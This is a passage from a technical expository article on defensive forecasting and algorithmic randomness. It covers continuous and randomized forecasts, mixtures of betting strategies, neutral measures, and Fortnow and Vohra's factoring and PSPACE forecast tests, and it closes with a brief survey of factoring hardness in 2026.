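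The original Skeptic, whose strategy is discontinuous, would still get rich from these forecasts, since every forecast below 0.5 precedes a 1 and every other forecast precedes a 0. But the two groups differ only in the fourth decimal place, so an observer whose readings may be off by 0.001 cannot separate them. To this observer, all the forecasts are about 0.5 and the event happens half the time, so the forecasts look calibrated.

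A more precise observer could still tell the groups apart, but Forecaster can defend against narrower ramps too. Vovk and colleagues consider a mixture of calibration tests that includes arbitrarily narrow weights around every possible forecast. Against Dawid's Reality, the defensive forecasts then converge to 0.5. Whatever finite precision an observer has, the forecasts eventually become too close together for the observer to detect the failure.

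Foster and Hart formalize this idea as *smooth calibration*, which pools nearby forecasts, with weights that fall off gradually with distance, before comparing them with the frequency of the event. Suppose a forecaster announces 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Each forecast is far from the frequency of rain on its own days, but together the 300 days include 90 rainy ones, which is exactly 30%. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic procedure can keep the smooth calibration error below any chosen level in the long run, even if Reality hears each forecast before choosing the outcome. The procedure needs to store only a fixed number of recent rounds.

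### Drawing the forecast at random

The second remedy lets Skeptic keep the jump. Reality commits to an outcome first, and Forecaster then tosses a fair coin to decide between 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d, where d is a small number. Skeptic's rule applies to whichever forecast the coin selects. For a Skeptic who buys one ticket below 0.5 and sells one ticket otherwise, the gains are:

| Forecast drawn | Stake | Gain if y = 1 | Gain if y = 0 |
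|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − d | 1 | 0.5 + d | −0.5 + d |
| 0.5 + d | −1 | −0.5 + d | 0.5 + d |
| Mean | | d | d |

Whatever the outcome, Skeptic gains only d per ticket on average, because Skeptic buys at 0.5 − d and sells at 0.5 + d. With d = 0.001, a Skeptic who stakes half the capital gains an average of 0.05% a round, compared with at least 25% when Reality could see the forecast.

If d stays the same, Skeptic can still exploit this small edge over many rounds. The best fraction of the capital to stake is about 4d, and the logarithm of the capital then grows by about 2d² a round on average. With d = 0.001, it would typically take about 2.3 million rounds to multiply the capital by 100. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proves a general result of this kind. If the forecasts that Forecaster might draw always keep some fixed minimum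 distance from one another, Reality and Skeptic can ensure that either Skeptic's capital is unbounded or the draws fail a test of their randomness. Forecaster must therefore make d smaller as the game goes on. Forecaster knows Skeptic's capital and rule, so it can choose d in round n to keep Skeptic's mean gain to at most ε/2ⁿ. The mean gains of all rounds then total at most ε.

Vovk and Shafer prove that randomization works against any rule, however irregular, as long as the stake is bounded in each round. They treat a single round as a game between Forecaster and Reality in which Reality receives Skeptic's gain. As in the proof of Levin's lemma, a minimax theorem allows Forecaster to move first. The theorem used here, by John von Neumann, requires that Forecaster be free to randomize and have a finite list of possible forecasts. Forecaster therefore uses a fine grid, and Skeptic's mean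 gain may slightly exceed zero.

Randomization also requires a precise statement of what it means for the draws to be random. Vovk and Shafer add a fourth player, Random Number Generator, who makes the draws. Forecaster tests them by betting against this player at the odds of the announced distribution, starting with capital F₀ = 1. With suitable bets, Forecaster can guarantee

Kₙ ≤ (1 + ε)Fₙ

in every round. Skeptic can thus become rich only if Forecaster also becomes rich at Random Number Generator's expense, which would discredit the draws. If the draws really are random, the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches 100 is at most (1 + ε)/100. This is almost exactly the protection enjoyed by a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. It is weaker than the guarantee against continuous rules, under which Skeptic's capital never rises at all.

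Since good randomized forecasts are possible for any sequence of outcomes, Vovk and Shafer conclude that there is very little content in the claim that a sequence follows some completely unknown probability distribution. By contrast, outcomes can refute a distribution that someone specifies in full beforehand.

### How smoothing connects the two remedies

Vovk showed in 2007 that the randomized method follows from the continuous one by smoothing Skeptic's moves. In the example above, the smoothing uses 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d as reference points. For each forecast p between them, it replaces Skeptic's gain with a weighted average of the gains at the two reference points, giving more weight to the nearer one. The averaged gain changes continuously with p, so the method for continuous rules can find a p, here 0.5, at which that gain is close to zero or negative for both outcomes.

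Forecaster announces one of the reference points, drawn with the weights as probabilities, instead of this p. When p is 0.5, the weights are equal, so the draw is a fair coin toss. By construction, Skeptic's mean gain from the draw is the averaged gain at p. It can be slightly positive because each bet is fair at its own reference point but not quite fair at p. This excess shrinks as the reference points get closer together.

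Vovk's general proof covers the whole range of forecasts with small overlapping neighbourhoods and averages Skeptic's gains across them. It shows that Forecaster needs very little randomness. In each round, Forecaster can choose at random among forecasts that lie within any chosen positive distance of one another, and never needs more of these forecasts than there are possible outcomes. If the outcomes are rain and no rain, Forecaster can toss a possibly biased coin to choose between two almost identical probabilities of rain.

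Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, had already noticed this for calibration. They construct a deterministic forecaster that passes every calibration test whose weight has a bounded slope, and then let each user round its forecasts at random. A user who wants two decimals rounds a public forecast of 0.8606 to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.8606. Reality may know the public forecast, but not how a particular user will round it. The rounded forecasts are then calibrated to within about the size of the rounding, even by the standard definition with sharp boundaries.

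Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an even simpler procedure for binary events. The forecaster uses the forecasts 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and tracks the average error of each, which is the event's observed frequency after that forecast minus the forecast. If some forecast has an error of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive error and the upper with a negative one, and picks one at random, with probabilities that make the two errors average to zero. Suppose N = 10 and it has rained 46% of the time after forecasts of 0.4 and 48% after forecasts of 0.5. The errors are then 0.06 and −0.02, so the forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4.

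In the long run, the expected calibration error is at most 1/(2N), or 0.05 in this example. No procedure restricted to these forecasts can guarantee a smaller error, because if it rains at random on 5% of days, the closest forecasts, 0 and 0.1, are both off by 0.05.

### From calibration to arbitrary tests

Research on randomized forecasts began with calibration. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated with probability one on every sequence of outcomes, provided each outcome is fixed before the forecast is revealed. Vovk notes that their work was independent of Levin's lemma, which already contained the continuous method. Others then extended the result to subsequences, and in 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, with Smorodinsky and Vohra, allowed the choice of subsequence to depend on both the earlier outcomes and the current forecast.

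In a separate paper, also from 2003, Sandroni went beyond calibration to general statistical tests, but he assumed that a probability measure generates the outcomes. Vovk and Shafer dropped this assumption. They acknowledge that Sergiu Hart and others had already used their minimax argument for calibration, and present the extension to arbitrary betting strategies as their contribution. The list of working papers at Royal Holloway dates their result to June 2003 and the theorem for continuous strategies to September 2004. Kakade and Foster presented their deterministic method at a conference in 2004.

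Foster and Hart (2021) explain why there are two families of results. Minimax theorems produce random forecasts that satisfy calibration with sharp boundaries, while fixed-point theorems produce deterministic forecasts that satisfy a continuous version of calibration.

### Is continuity a reasonable requirement?

Vovk and Shafer defend the continuity requirement by arguing that only continuous functions of real numbers are computable. A program cannot read infinitely many digits, so it must use better and better approximations to the forecast. If the forecast is exactly 0.5, each approximation is also consistent with a number slightly below 0.5, so a program that must buy below 0.5 and sell at 0.5 could never decide. Vovk links this argument to the "continuity principle" of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

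The argument is sound for forecasts of unlimited precision, but published forecasts usually have only a few digits, and a program can easily tell whether a two-decimal forecast is below 0.50. Forecaster's guarantee also fails if the rules of the game allow only two decimals, because the point at which a continuous stake is zero may lie between two permitted forecasts. Forecaster must be able to announce forecasts more finely than Skeptic's rule can distinguish them, and computability ensures this only if the number of digits is unlimited.

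A second defence of the requirement is that it excludes few tests of interest. The strategies that Shafer and Vovk constructed for the classical laws of probability, including the law of the iterated logarithm and the central limit theorem, are continuous or easy to make continuous. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous strategy. This is good evidence about the classical laws, but not about everything people check in practice.

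The usual check of calibration, for example, sorts forecasts into bins with sharp edges. FiveThirtyEight reported in 2019 that 107,962 of its forecasts fell in its 10% bin, and that 9% of those events happened. A Skeptic who bets separately in each bin has a discontinuous strategy, and Dawid's Reality can make this Skeptic rich. Replacing the sharp edges with gradual weights would give FiveThirtyEight nearly the same result unless many forecasts lay close to an edge and the outcomes depended on which side they fell. There is no obvious reason for election results to depend on that.

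Users of forecasts have thresholds too. Foster and Hart describe travellers who take an umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds 20%, 70% or 99%, depending on their temperament. They argue that a traveller close to the threshold is nearly indifferent and can switch gradually by randomizing between the two actions, and that continuous calibration is then enough. It is not enough for a traveller who keeps a sharp threshold at 0.5. Against Dawid's Reality, this traveller would carry an umbrella on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one.

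Randomization protects against sharp thresholds only if Reality can't learn the forecast or predict the random number generator before choosing the outcome. Otherwise, Dawid's construction works again. Foster and Hart compare this to games such as matching pennies, in which a random choice is no use once the opponent has seen it. In Vovk and Shafer's game, Reality may move after the draw, but they explicitly assume that Reality will not choose outcomes to make the draws look bad. This assumption is easy to accept for rain, which doesn't depend on anyone's random numbers, but much harder to accept when people read the forecast and act on it.

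Suppose a city publishes a forecast c of the share of commuters who will drive tomorrow, and a high forecast persuades some of them to stay at home, so that the actual share is 0.8 − 0.5c. A secret forecast would be useless because the commuters need to see it. Only one forecast comes true, c = 0.8/1.5, or about 53%. Foster and Hart show that a smoothly calibrated forecaster will announce values close to such a self-consistent forecast in most rounds, without knowing how the commuters respond. Continuity is therefore the better remedy for public forecasts that influence their own outcomes, although an opponent can still exploit sharp thresholds.

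## Many tests at once and the limit set by computability

A forecaster who can defeat one continuous strategy can defeat a list of them by treating the list as a single Skeptic who divides the money among the strategies. Vovk and colleagues did this for calibration, and the same method covers infinite lists. A computer program can carry it out if another program can generate the list. But no program can list all computable strategies, and for every forecasting program, some computable strategy can make Skeptic rich.

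### Dividing the capital

Give strategy i a share wᵢ of the starting capital, called its weight, and let the weights add up to 1. Write Kₙ(i) for the capital that strategy i would have after n rounds if it had started with 1. Its account then holds wᵢKₙ(i), and Skeptic's total capital is

Kₙ = w₁Kₙ(1) + w₂Kₙ(2) + w₃Kₙ(3) + …

The combined stake is the weighted sum of the separate stakes. If the list is finite and each strategy is continuous, the combined stake is continuous too, so Forecaster can keep Kₙ from rising above 1. If no strategy ever goes into debt, no term of the sum is negative, and each term is at most 1. Therefore

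Kₙ(i) ≤ 1/wᵢ

in every round, whatever Reality does. The condition about debt is essential. If two strategies with weights of 1/2 could borrow, one might reach 20 while the other fell to −18, and the total would still be 1.

An infinite sum of continuous functions may not be continuous, so when the list of strategies is infinite, Skeptic can start strategy i at round i. Each round then involves only finitely many stakes, and the bound applies to the growth of strategy i's money from round i onwards.

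With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the limits are:

| Strategy | Weight | Highest possible capital | Evidence on Jeffreys's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | Bare mention |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | Substantial |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | Substantial |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | Strong |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | Very strong |
| 7 | 1/128 | 128 | Decisive |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | Decisive |

A critic who counts all the accounts together never has evidence against the forecasts, but one who chose strategy 7 beforehand and used nothing else could end up with decisive evidence. Defensive forecasting ensures that the capital of a strategy of weight w never exceeds 1/w. If Forecaster instead announced the true probabilities, the strategy's capital would reach 1/w with probability at most w.

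Forecaster can guard better against the later strategies with weights that shrink more slowly. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …, 1/(i(i + 1)) also add up to 1, and they limit strategy 20's capital to 420, compared with about a million under the halving weights. If this strategy gains 5% every round, it reaches its limit after about 124 rounds instead of 284. No weights can treat infinitely many strategies equally, because equal positive shares would add up to more than the whole capital.

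### Two bettors and Bayes' rule

For some strategies, defeating the mixture amounts to a familiar statistical calculation. A Kelly bettor follows a rule for sizing bets due to the engineer John Kelly, and chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of the capital. If the bettor has capital K and gives the event a probability of b, the stake at forecast p is

K(b − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The capital then becomes Kb/p if the event happens and K(1 − b)/(1 − p) if it does not.

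Suppose two Kelly bettors start with half the money each, and one always believes 0.8 while the other always believes 0.2. At a forecast of 0.5, the first wants to buy 0.6 tickets and the second wants to sell 0.6 tickets, so the combined stake is zero. Forecaster announces 0.5. If the event happens, 0.3 passes from the second bettor to the first, and the next safe forecast is 0.68. The game might continue like this:

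| Round | Capital of the 0.8 bettor | Capital of the 0.2 bettor | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0 |

In every round, the forecast is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by the bettors' current money. In round 2, for example, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A Kelly bettor's stake grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, but the combined stake still has a zero in between, because it is positive near 0 and negative near 1.

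A Bayesian statistician would announce the same numbers. Suppose the statistician knows that a coin lands on 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and considers both equally likely at first. After a 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is also the first bettor's new share of the money. The statistician's probability for another 1 is then 0.68.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove both facts for any number of bettors. In the market they study, the price settles where the bettors want to buy as many tickets as they want to sell, which is also where a defensive forecaster would set the forecast. In one simulation, 100 bettors started with equal wealth and beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the event had probability 0.5 in each round. Over 150 rounds the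 price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, although no bettor's belief changed. In a run where the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about 2/3.

The forecasts change if the bettors are more cautious. When Beygelzimer and colleagues let each bettor stake only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and followed a frequency in which each outcome counted 4% less than the one after it.

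For Kelly bettors, the 1/w bound also limits how much worse the forecasts can be than the best bettor's beliefs. A forecaster's *log loss* is the sum of −ln q over all rounds, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In each round, a Kelly bettor's capital is multiplied by the ratio of the bettor's q to Forecaster's, so the logarithm of its total growth is Forecaster's log loss minus the bettor's. This difference is at most ln(1/w). In the example with two bettors, Forecaster's *regret*, its loss beyond that of the best bettor in hindsight, is therefore at most ln 2, or about 0.69. This limit applies to the whole game, however long it lasts and whoever chooses the outcomes.

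How useful the bound is depends on how good the bettors are. If the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, Forecaster announces 0.5 before each 1 and 0.68 before each 0. Forecaster then loses about 1.83 in every two rounds, exactly as much as each bettor would, while someone who always announces 0.5 loses only 1.39.

### Finding a safe forecast with a program

Vovk states that for any computable law of probability, a computable forecaster can produce forecasts that are ideal for that law. So if a program can carry out a continuous strategy for Skeptic, another program can withstand it. The proof in the previous sections does not quite establish this, because it requires Forecaster to find a zero of the stake function, and no single program can do that for every such function.

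A program for Skeptic's strategy computes the stake at a given forecast to any desired accuracy, but may never give it exactly. Suppose the stake is

- t + 1/3 − p for forecasts below 1/3,
- t for forecasts between 1/3 and 2/3,
- t + 2/3 − p for forecasts above 2/3,

where t is a number very close to zero. If t is slightly positive, the only zero is just above 2/3. If t is slightly negative, the only zero is just below 1/3. A program that must announce a forecast within 0.1 of a zero has to stop computing digits of t at some point. If all the digits so far are zeros, t could still have either sign, and no forecast is within 0.1 of both 1/3 and 2/3.

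Forecaster can get around this by allowing Skeptic a tiny gain that shrinks from round to round, as Vovk does for randomized forecasts. Choose a small number ε and let δ = ε/2ⁿ in round n. The program then searches for any one of the following:

- proof that S(1) is greater than −δ, in which case it announces 1;
- proof that S(0) is less than δ, in which case it announces 0;
- a fraction p for which S(p) provably lies between −δ and δ, in which case it announces p.

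If neither of the first two inequalities holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it has a zero in between, and any fraction close enough to that zero works. A sufficiently accurate approximation can confirm a strict inequality, so the search always ends. In the example above, the program can announce 0.5 once it establishes that t is between −δ and δ.

Skeptic gains at most δ in each round, and δ shrinks over the rounds so that the total gain is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the permitted gain is 0.005 in the first round and about 0.00001 in the tenth, and Skeptic's capital never exceeds 1.01. A strategy with weight w can therefore multiply its money by at most 1.01/w.

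The method also works for an infinite list of strategies if a single program can generate the list and run every strategy on it. Strategy i starts in round i, so Forecaster only has to run n strategies in round n.

### Why no program withstands every computable test

Suppose a program F computes each forecast from the earlier outcomes. Dawid's construction, adjusted so that nobody has to decide whether a forecast is exactly 0.5, then produces a sequence of outcomes on which F does badly. In each round:

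1. Run F to find its forecast p to within 1/6, and call the result a.
2. If a is less than 1/2, let the outcome be 1. Otherwise, let it be 0.

When the outcome is 1, p is less than 2/3, and when the outcome is 0, p is at least 1/3. F therefore never gives the actual outcome a probability above 2/3. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) uses the same limit.

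Because F is a program, the sequence of outcomes is computable, so Skeptic can run the same construction and learn each outcome in advance. With capital K, Skeptic buys K tickets if the outcome will be 1 and sells K tickets if it will be 0. Both stakes are legal at every forecast. The gain is K times the probability that F gave to the wrong outcome, which is at least K/3. The capital therefore grows by a factor of at least 4/3 in every round, exceeding 100 after 17 rounds and increasing without bound.

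Requiring continuity doesn't help F, because the stake in each round here is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the forecast, which makes it a continuous function of the forecast. In Dawid's original example, though, a ramp gave Forecaster a safe choice.

The construction doesn't contradict the theorem on defensive forecasting. A forecaster told this stake in advance would announce 1 whenever it was positive and 0 whenever negative, so Skeptic would gain nothing. But F computes its forecasts from the outcomes alone, and Skeptic designs the strategy after seeing F's program. If the program also took Skeptic's stake function as an input, Skeptic could not predict the forecast without first deciding on the stake.

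For example, suppose F always announces 0.5. The construction then produces only 0s, and Skeptic sells tickets in every round. A second program can defend against this strategy by always announcing 0. But against the second program the construction produces only 1s, and a new Skeptic gets rich by buying tickets at price 0. A third program could defend against both strategies, but another strategy would beat it. So for each computable continuous strategy there is a computable forecaster that defends against it, but no computable forecaster defends against all such strategies.

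Therefore, no program can list all the computable continuous strategies that never go into debt. If one could, Forecaster could compute their mixture and withstand them all, which the construction rules out. The obstacle is that some programs run forever without producing a stake, and, as Alan Turing proved, no program can identify all of them.

Safe forecasts against all these strategies exist, but no program can compute them. There are only countably many programs, so the strategies can be combined into a single mixture, and the theorem supplies a safe forecast against it in every round. Canel proves a similar result for tests of whole sequences. For any countable family of tests, computable or not, there is a single test that dominates them all, and some probability measure passes that test.

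### Universal tests and neutral measures

Levin avoided the problem of programs that never answer by requiring only that a test's score, which is its evidence against a measure P, be *lower semicomputable*. This means that a program can produce better and better lower bounds for the score but need not determine how close they are. A program that runs forever and prints nothing is then a test whose score is always zero, so it can stay on the list.

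Some programs on the list give scores whose average under P exceeds the permitted limit of 1. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* describes a way to trim them. Each program may raise its scores only while their average under P stays below 2. A genuine test never reaches an average of 2, so trimming leaves it unchanged. Adding up the trimmed scores, with weights that total less than 1/2, gives a new test that includes all the others.

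*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) calls this test *universal* because every other test's score is at most a constant times the universal test's score. For a test with weight w in the sum, the constant is 1/w, as in a mixture of betting strategies. If the universal test never gives a score above 1, that test never gives a score above 1/w.

A neutral measure, which Levin's lemma provides, is a measure P for which the universal test's score is at most 1 for every sequence.

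Canel interprets the universal test as a search for a better theory. The test constructs the best alternative hypothesis that an algorithm can derive from P. P passes if it gives every possible initial sequence of outcomes at least as much probability as the alternative does. Canel describes measures that pass such demanding tests as "somewhat perverse and pathological".

Day and Miller's *Randomness for Non-Computable Measures* shows that a neutral measure gives positive probability to every computable infinite sequence, such as rain every day forever or the binary digits of π. For a fair coin, each of these sequences has probability zero. A neutral measure also gives positive probability to at least one sequence that passes every algorithmic test of randomness for a fair coin.

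No neutral measure is computable. If one were, a program could use the same construction that was used against the program F, building a sequence bit by bit and always choosing a bit whose conditional probability is at most 2/3. The first n bits would have probability at most (2/3)ⁿ, so the whole sequence would have probability zero. But the sequence would be computable, and a neutral measure must give every computable sequence a positive probability.

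Péter Gács proved a stronger result in *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*. When the outcome is a natural number or infinity, no program can approximate, even from one side, the probabilities that a neutral measure assigns to the natural numbers. Here is a simplified version of his argument for approximation from above.

Suppose a program can produce better and better upper bounds for the probability of each number under some measure ν. For each n, search for a number yₙ whose probability provably lies below 2⁻ⁿ. There must be such numbers, since infinitely many probabilities add up to at most 1. Now define a test that gives the outcome yₙ a score of

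1 / (n(n + 1)P(yₙ)).

The average score is the sum of each outcome's score times its probability. P(yₙ) cancels, leaving 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1, so this is a valid test for any measure P. But under ν, yₙ scores more than 2ⁿ/(n(n + 1)), which is about 2,500 for n = 20 and grows without limit. The universal test's score is at least a fixed fraction of this one, so ν is not neutral. Approximation from below needs a longer proof, because a probability that looks small now may turn out to be large.

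The result depends somewhat on how one defines a test. Levin's original definition had extra conditions, and Gács notes that they make it possible to approximate from below something similar to a neutral measure, except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1. Vovk says these conditions reduce the problem of non-computability but do not completely solve it.

A program needs extra information to compute a neutral measure. Day and Miller show that a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is enough. Such an extension proves or disproves every statement of arithmetic, and no program can produce one unaided.

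Day and Miller explain why access to a neutral measure's probabilities doesn't let one construct a sequence that is too unlikely under that measure. A program has to read the probabilities from an infinite list of approximations, and the same measure has many such lists. For each list, there is a sequence that looks non-random when that list is used. But a sequence is non-random for the measure only if it looks non-random with every list, and under a neutral measure no sequence does.

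A neutral measure resembles the mixture of Kelly bettors, with a share of the capital for every hypothesis that an algorithm can generate. Ray Solomonoff had proposed a similar universal mixture for prediction, which is also not computable, and proved that it predicts well whenever the outcomes come from a computable probability measure. Gács suggests investigating whether a true neutral measure would predict even better.

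### The classes a program can handle

A program can protect itself against a smaller class of strategies if it can list them and run each one. The strategies must also be continuous and stay out of debt. Forecaster does not have to examine unknown programs to check these properties, because it can build them into the list:

- **Debt:** If a strategy asks for an illegal stake, replace it with the nearest legal one. This keeps a continuous strategy continuous.
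- **Continuity:** Accept only stakes written as formulas in p, made up of operations such as addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers.
- **Running time:** Give each program a time limit, and set its stake to zero if it has not produced a formula by then.

Logical induction lists its traders in a similar way. The time limit distinguishes such a list from the impossible list of all computable strategies. The limit excludes strategies that would find a good bet just after time runs out, but it guarantees that Forecaster never has to wait forever.

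Defeating the mixture takes more computation than running any one strategy on the list, because in round n Forecaster has to run the first n strategies and then search for a safe forecast. Forecaster is still a program, so some computable strategy can simulate it and get rich. That strategy cannot be on the list, because the 1/w bound limits the winnings of every listed strategy. To simulate Forecaster step by step, Skeptic would have to run all the listed strategies too, which would take more computing time than strategies on the list are allowed.

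## Tests that are quick to run but hard to pass

Skeptic must choose each stake before seeing the outcome. An inspector can instead wait until the game is over, read all the forecasts and outcomes, and return a verdict of pass or fail. In such a *record test*, the inspector can use the last outcome to judge the first forecast. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether record tests can distinguish between a forecaster who knows how the outcomes arise and one who knows nothing.

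### Judging a finished record

Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, set two standards for a record test of n rounds.

- The test *passes the truth* with probability 1 − ε if a forecaster who announces the true conditional probabilities passes with at least that probability, whatever probability measure generates the outcomes.
- A forecaster *ignorantly passes* the test with probability 1 − ε if it passes with at least that probability on every sequence of outcomes. The forecaster may randomize, and the probability refers only to its own random draws.

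Any strategy for Skeptic can be turned into a record test that fails Forecaster if Skeptic's capital ever reaches 1/ε. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, Forecaster fails this test with probability at most ε.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that if a test of fixed length passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, some randomized forecaster can pass it with the same probability without knowing the truth. The proof uses Fan's minimax theorem in the same way as the proof of Levin's lemma. It yields a single probability distribution over forecasting rules that does as well against every Reality as announcing the true probabilities would, even if Reality always produces the same sequence.

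Such a forecaster needs little computation for some tests. *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) describes a test that adds a penalty point when a forecast below 0.5 precedes a 1 or a forecast of at least 0.5 precedes a 0, and subtracts a point otherwise. The test fails anyone whose average stays above a small limit after many rounds. Dawid's Reality would give any deterministic forecaster a penalty point in every round.

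A randomized forecaster can pass by keeping two tallies. Let a be the excess of 0s over 1s after high forecasts, and b the excess of 1s over 0s after low forecasts, counting a negative excess as zero. The forecaster announces 1/4 with probability a/(a + b) and 3/4 otherwise. For example, if a = 6 and b = 2, it announces 1/4 with probability 3/4. If the next outcome is 1, b² rises from 4 to 9 with probability 3/4, and a² falls from 36 to 25 with probability 1/4, so a² + b² grows by 1 on average. The average increase is never more than 1 per round, so the tallies typically grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and the average penalty shrinks towards zero.

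### What the uninformed forecaster has to compute

Sandroni's theorem places no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra constructed tests that a forecaster could ignorantly pass only with a great deal of computing power.

Fortnow and Vohra's simplest test takes slightly longer to run than the forecaster it defeats. For a deterministic program F, it uses a sequence s* in which each outcome is chosen so that F gives it a probability of at most 1/2, much as in the argument against computable forecasters in general. The test fails a forecaster only if the outcomes are exactly s* and the forecaster gave that sequence a probability below ε, so a truthful forecaster fails with probability below ε. F gives the first five outcomes of s* a joint probability of at most 1/32, so with ε = 0.05 it fails within five rounds. By taking turns among all programs with the same time limit,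 Fortnow and Vohra also construct one sequence on which each program eventually fails. They call this result unsurprising because the test has more computing time than the forecasters.

The *factoring test* runs much faster than any known program that could pass it without knowing how the outcomes are generated. It reads the outcomes as the binary digits of a whole number m followed by a list of prime numbers.

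1. If the list is not the complete prime factorization of m, written in a fixed order, the forecaster passes.
2. If it is, the test multiplies together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the actual digits of the list.
3. The forecaster passes if the product is at least ε, and fails otherwise.

For example, let m be 15, or 1111 in binary, and let the list be 101 and 011, which stand for 5 and 3. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 gives these six digits a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016, and fails if ε = 0.05. One who gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 gives all six a probability of about 0.53 and passes.

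The test is quick to run because a program can multiply numbers and recognize primes in polynomial time. Padding the record with extra outcomes makes the running time proportional to the record's length. A truthful forecaster is also likely to pass. Each m has only one factorization, so only one list can make the forecaster fail. If a truthful forecaster gives that list a probability below ε, the list appears with a probability below ε.

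Now suppose a program ignorantly passes the test. Anyone can use it to factor a number m:

1. Give the program the digits of m as the first outcomes.
2. Ask for its forecast of the next digit, and toss a coin that lands on 1 with that probability.
3. Report the result to the program as the next outcome, and repeat until the list is complete.

If Reality had produced the true factors, the program would have passed, so it must give them a probability of at least ε. The coin tosses therefore spell out the factors with at least that probability. With ε = 0.05, 59 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of about 95%, and multiplication shows which attempt worked. (This is the argument for deterministic programs. Fortnow and Vohra say that it extends to randomized ones.)

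A forecaster that can factor can pass without knowing anything about Reality. It can predict the correct factors after every m, and if Reality produces something else, the forecaster still passes, however poor its forecasts were.

The hardest of the tests concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory bounded by a power of the input length and no limit on time. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A complete winning plan may be far too long to check, but Adi Shamir proved that for every problem in PSPACE, a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast verifier of a true claim by answering a series of random questions.

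The *PSPACE test* reads the outcomes as a conversation in which a verifier questions a prover about a claim of length n. Forecaster fails if the answers would convince the verifier but Forecaster gave each question a very low probability and gave the answers a joint probability of at most 1/n. A truthful forecaster rarely fails, because when the questions are unpredictable, almost always only one set of answers is convincing. A forecaster who ignorantly passes has to predict those answers. A prover that draws its answers at random from these forecasts convinces the verifier of a true claim about once in n attempts, and almost never of a false one. The forecaster's program could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE.

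Quick programs can pass the usual calibration tests without any information about how the data are generated. Fortnow and Vohra's conclusion that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms is therefore too sweeping.

### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but no polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers was publicly known at the end of November 2026. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of rumours that an AI company had such an algorithm.

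The proven bounds on factoring time have improved, however. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, gives a computer-checked proof that, for every k, a deterministic program can factor n-digit binary numbers in at most a constant times 2^(n/k) steps. This bound grows more slowly than an exponential, but it is not polynomial. In November, Google's AI system Cogentic found a randomized algorithm with a proven running time of the same form as the one usually assumed, without proof, for the number field sieve, the best practical method. According to Cook (2026), in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, the algorithm's running time varies but its answers are always right. Yang (2026), in *Google Research Publishes Six Mathematics Papers Completed by AI*, reports that a constant in the bound is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the sieve, so the algorithm brings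 no practical gain. The largest RSA challenge number factored by September had 896 binary digits, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers numbers with 2,048 binary digits still out of reach for ordinary computers.

A large quantum computer could factor in polynomial time and so pass the factoring test. The same construction works with any problem whose answer is unique, easy to check and hard to find, but the problem must be chosen carefully. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026) describes a new quantum algorithm for certain structured problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had adopted these problems because they seemed hard even for quantum computers. The algorithm takes slightly more than polynomial time, though it is still impractical. General lattice problems apparently remain hard.

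The PSPACE test relies on the safer assumption that quick randomized programs cannot solve every problem in PSPACE (BPP ≠ PSPACE). A proof that P = NP would make every problem with quickly checkable solutions quickly solvable, but even that is not known to refute the assumption. At the end of November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) had found only rumours of such a proof.

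### Checking factors and betting on them

Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test has a consequence for defensive forecasting. They do not discuss betting, so the argument below is an inference from their construction.

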